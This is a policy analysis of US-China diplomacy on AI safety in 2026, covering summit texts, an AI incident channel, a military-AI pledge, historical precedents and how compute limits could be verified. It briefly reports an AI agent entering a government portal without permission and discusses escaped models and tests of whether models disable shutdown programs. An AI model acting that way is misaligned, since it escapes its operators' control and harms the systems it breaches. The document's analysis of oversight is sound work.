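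Trump rejected the slowdown that several leading American developers wanted in September 2026. That slowdown would have followed the most plausible version of the hawks' argument, in which a government uses the national lead to make all its companies more careful at once. If every leading American developer had to spend the same two months on testing, none would fall behind the others, and the national lead would cover the delay even if China did not slow down.

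## Can the rivals agree on safety while they compete?

A slowdown that lasted longer than America's lead would need China's agreement. The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the talks ended without a joint statement. The two sides agreed on a narrower subject that November. After President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, both governments reported that the leaders wanted people to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

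Outsiders cannot check whether either country is keeping its promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but the promise is believable because no leader wants a machine that could start a nuclear war without human approval. Promises about other uses of AI are harder to make, since both countries expect to gain from those uses.

### What the 2026 summits produced

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the May meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expresses less certainty about what the summit's new consultation channels would achieve.

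Economic officials prepared for the September summit in New York, where they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

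The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side, and they are nearly identical. The governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents.

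Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the White House's name for AI in general. Bessent then added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second would cover only major operations. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

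| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next round "by November" | "AI Dialogue", next round "in November" |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed | The text says "AI" |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Absent from the state news agency's report of the meeting |

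None of these is a signed agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the September summit as ending without a formal agreement on AI. The two texts published soon afterwards were not one either, because each government issued its own. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That memorandum covers military crises in general.

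The military pledge is the least certain of the four. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it mentions no agreement about armed forces. Beijing may have left a private promise out of a short report, or Bessent may have taken a general remark by Xi to be about the military. By contrast, both governments published the nuclear pledge they made in Lima.

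The disagreement over "super intelligence" is another reason for caution. The White House said in September that the two sides had agreed to use the term, but China's text a day later did not use it. The dialogue is about AI in general, despite the name the Americans give it.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and immunity from international courts. AI is not on the list, although the meeting was an obvious chance to ask Russia to join the 2024 pledge on AI and nuclear weapons.

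### Did the November dialogue meet?

By early December it was unclear whether the promised round had taken place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC mention a dialogue session.

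The silence is weak evidence that the round was delayed. China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a new joint body on tariffs, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and a first meeting on AI would have been at least as newsworthy. But the governments may have preferred to keep an AI meeting quiet, or they may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange.

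The September passages on AI also do not specify who will staff the incident channel. Bessent's part in the talks suggests a role for the Treasury, which helps run the American scheme for reviewing frontier models, but it would rarely be the first to notice an escaped model. The developer or the victim would probably notice first, then the agencies that watch for cyberattacks. On the Chinese side, the internet regulator, the state security ministry and the foreign ministry could all claim the job. Berkowitz adds that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report. If the threshold is too low, officials will learn to ignore the messages, and if it is too high, they may not send a warning when one would help.

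### Trump and Xi on rules for AI

In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, as he had at the United Nations in September, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July.

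The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Trump objects to rules that would bind American companies, which an incident channel would not do. Xi's call for human control is easy to support because it sets no limit on what Chinese companies may build. China's guidance for its own developers is more specific about the danger, but it is mostly advisory.

Each government also suspected that restraint would help the other. In September Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese state media accused Dario Amodei of spreading the same fears to give America an advantage. These claims about who would gain from a slowdown contradict each other, and both may be wrong. Within weeks, though, the two governments had agreed to talk, and Beijing was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue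 with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)).

### The sceptics' case

Many American sceptics expect China to cheat. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wanted Washington to use the September summit as a "maintenance check" on what Beijing had already promised, and to avoid strategic concessions. Its advice covered the whole relationship with China, but sceptics can cite a case closer to AI. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

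Another objection is that talks would slow only America. An American promise to pause would be hard to break in secret, because journalists, courts, Congress and the developers' own employees would be watching. The Chinese government faces much less scrutiny at home. This is a strong argument against a mutual slowdown that nobody can check, but it hardly applies to the September texts, which do not require anyone to slow down.

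Beijing could also use the dialogue as a bargaining chip. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, a warning about Taiwan comes directly after Xi's remarks on AI. The AI dialogue is also linked to tariff cuts, farm purchases and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so a quarrel over any of them could end it. The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

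Although safety talks are linked to other disputes, the two countries' leaders still met in November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. But a crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test than an ordinary trade dispute.

Some people in China are just as suspicious. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that more American restrictions would follow. The US did later tighten chip restrictions, although the Megaspeed smuggling scandal explains the timing better than the talks do.

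Competition would limit joint action on safety even if neither side cheated, according to Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who thinks a faster race might be more stable. She told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent, for example, told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

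### What can work without trust

Incident warnings avoid most of these objections because the receiver can check them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's system and might well have suspected American spies. A warning could have included the fact that a model had escaped, the internet addresses it was using and instructions for shutting it out. The officials could have looked for those addresses in their own records, so they could have acted on the warning without believing the explanation.

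Governments could also use the channel to lie. One caught hacking could blame a runaway model, and the excuse might be hard to disprove the first time. Even honest warnings reveal a weakness to a rival, and neither side is likely to report an accident with a secret military system. The channel is most useful for accidents at companies, which account for the break-ins disclosed so far. In September OpenAI itself called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing national security concerns and threats.

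Sharing testing methods requires even less trust. If Chinese researchers devise a test of whether a model will disable the program meant to shut it down, American testers can run it on their own models to check whether it works. Tests for loss of control are a better place to start than hacking tests, which are harder to share because Washington classifies its own. However, sharing a test does not show that the other side uses it.

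Jervis asked how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. The loss would be smaller with these measures than with more ambitious ones. America is no worse off if China never uses the warning channel than if the channel didn't exist, but it could lose its lead if China secretly breaks a joint pause. A government can therefore accept the channel and refuse the pause without contradicting itself.

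### The 1963 hotline

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and the link opened that August. It carried typed messages between teleprinters, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. The memorandum's annex set out the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment each side would supply.

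The hotline was useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders, who had ships in the same waters, might otherwise have thought that America was joining the war. A warning about an escaped AI model would serve much the same purpose, explaining an alarming event before the rival could misread it.

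The hotline did not require the two sides to like each other or give up any weapons, and the arms race continued for decades while it was in place. It also had agreed equipment, a defined purpose and operators on duty at both ends, which the AI channel still lacks.

Even a well-equipped hotline fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Regular test messages and reports of small incidents would give officials practice before a crisis and show early whether anyone was answering.

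### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The ban on biological weapons shows how an agreement can fail when cheating matters and nobody can detect it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty had no system of inspections, and within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992.

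The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had kept its word but had no good way to prove that it had ended its biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to America, recalled believing that the Americans were still making these weapons. Inspections would have made cheating harder and removed one reason for it.

AI equipment also has both peaceful and military uses. Just as the vessels that grow bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, a data centre that trains a chatbot can train a model to pick bombing targets. But a small laboratory can work on a dangerous germ, while training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, so the training is much easier to detect.

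### What inspectors could check

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would need about 29,000 H200 chips working for 100 days if the developer got 40 per cent of each chip's top speed. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a building of that size, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Inspectors could count the chips and read the electricity meter.

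Chips are also relatively easy to count at the source, because a few factories make the most advanced ones. A register could record each chip's owner and location. But a register based on legal sales would miss the many chips smuggled into China. It would also miss Huawei's chips, unless China opened its factories to inspection.

It is much harder to learn what the chips are doing, and so whether a rival has stopped training. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but the centre's chips could switch from serving customers to training a new model with little visible change. Power use and network traffic give some clues, but an operator could try to disguise them. A developer could also split a training run across several smaller sites. Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, so any fixed computing threshold will catch fewer models with that ability over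 time.

| Promise | What outsiders could check today | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of AI incidents | Whether a warning matches the victim's own records | Incidents the victim never noticed |
| Limit the number of AI chips | Legal sales, large data centres | Smuggled chips, small sites |
| Limit large training runs | Whether a site has enough chips and power | What the chips are computing |
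| Test models before release | Open-weight models, by testing them again | Closed models and those used only inside a company |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing | The weapon's software and how carefully a person reviews its advice |

America has an unusual advantage in checking its rival's models, because many of the best Chinese ones are open-weight. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 without needing Beijing's permission, whereas Chinese testers cannot examine the parameters of Claude or GPT. The advantage will shrink if more Chinese companies follow Alibaba and keep their strongest models closed.

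The promise Bessent described is the hardest to verify. A software setting can determine whether a weapon waits for a person's approval, and its owner could change that setting after an inspection. A person might also approve dozens of a machine's suggestions an hour without considering any of them, and an army could still report that a human was involved. Armies have good reason to keep people in charge of large operations but less reason when a missile is seconds away, and the word "major" may allow machines to act alone in such cases.

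Any agreement to limit computing power would need inspections that China has reasons to refuse. Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. It could make the same argument about its data centres. Inspectors might also learn things that would help American developers, and Washington would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors. To win China's consent, America could offer it more chips in return for letting inspectors see how it uses them. America would then learn more about Chinese AI, but would give up some of the lead that the chip controls are meant to protect.
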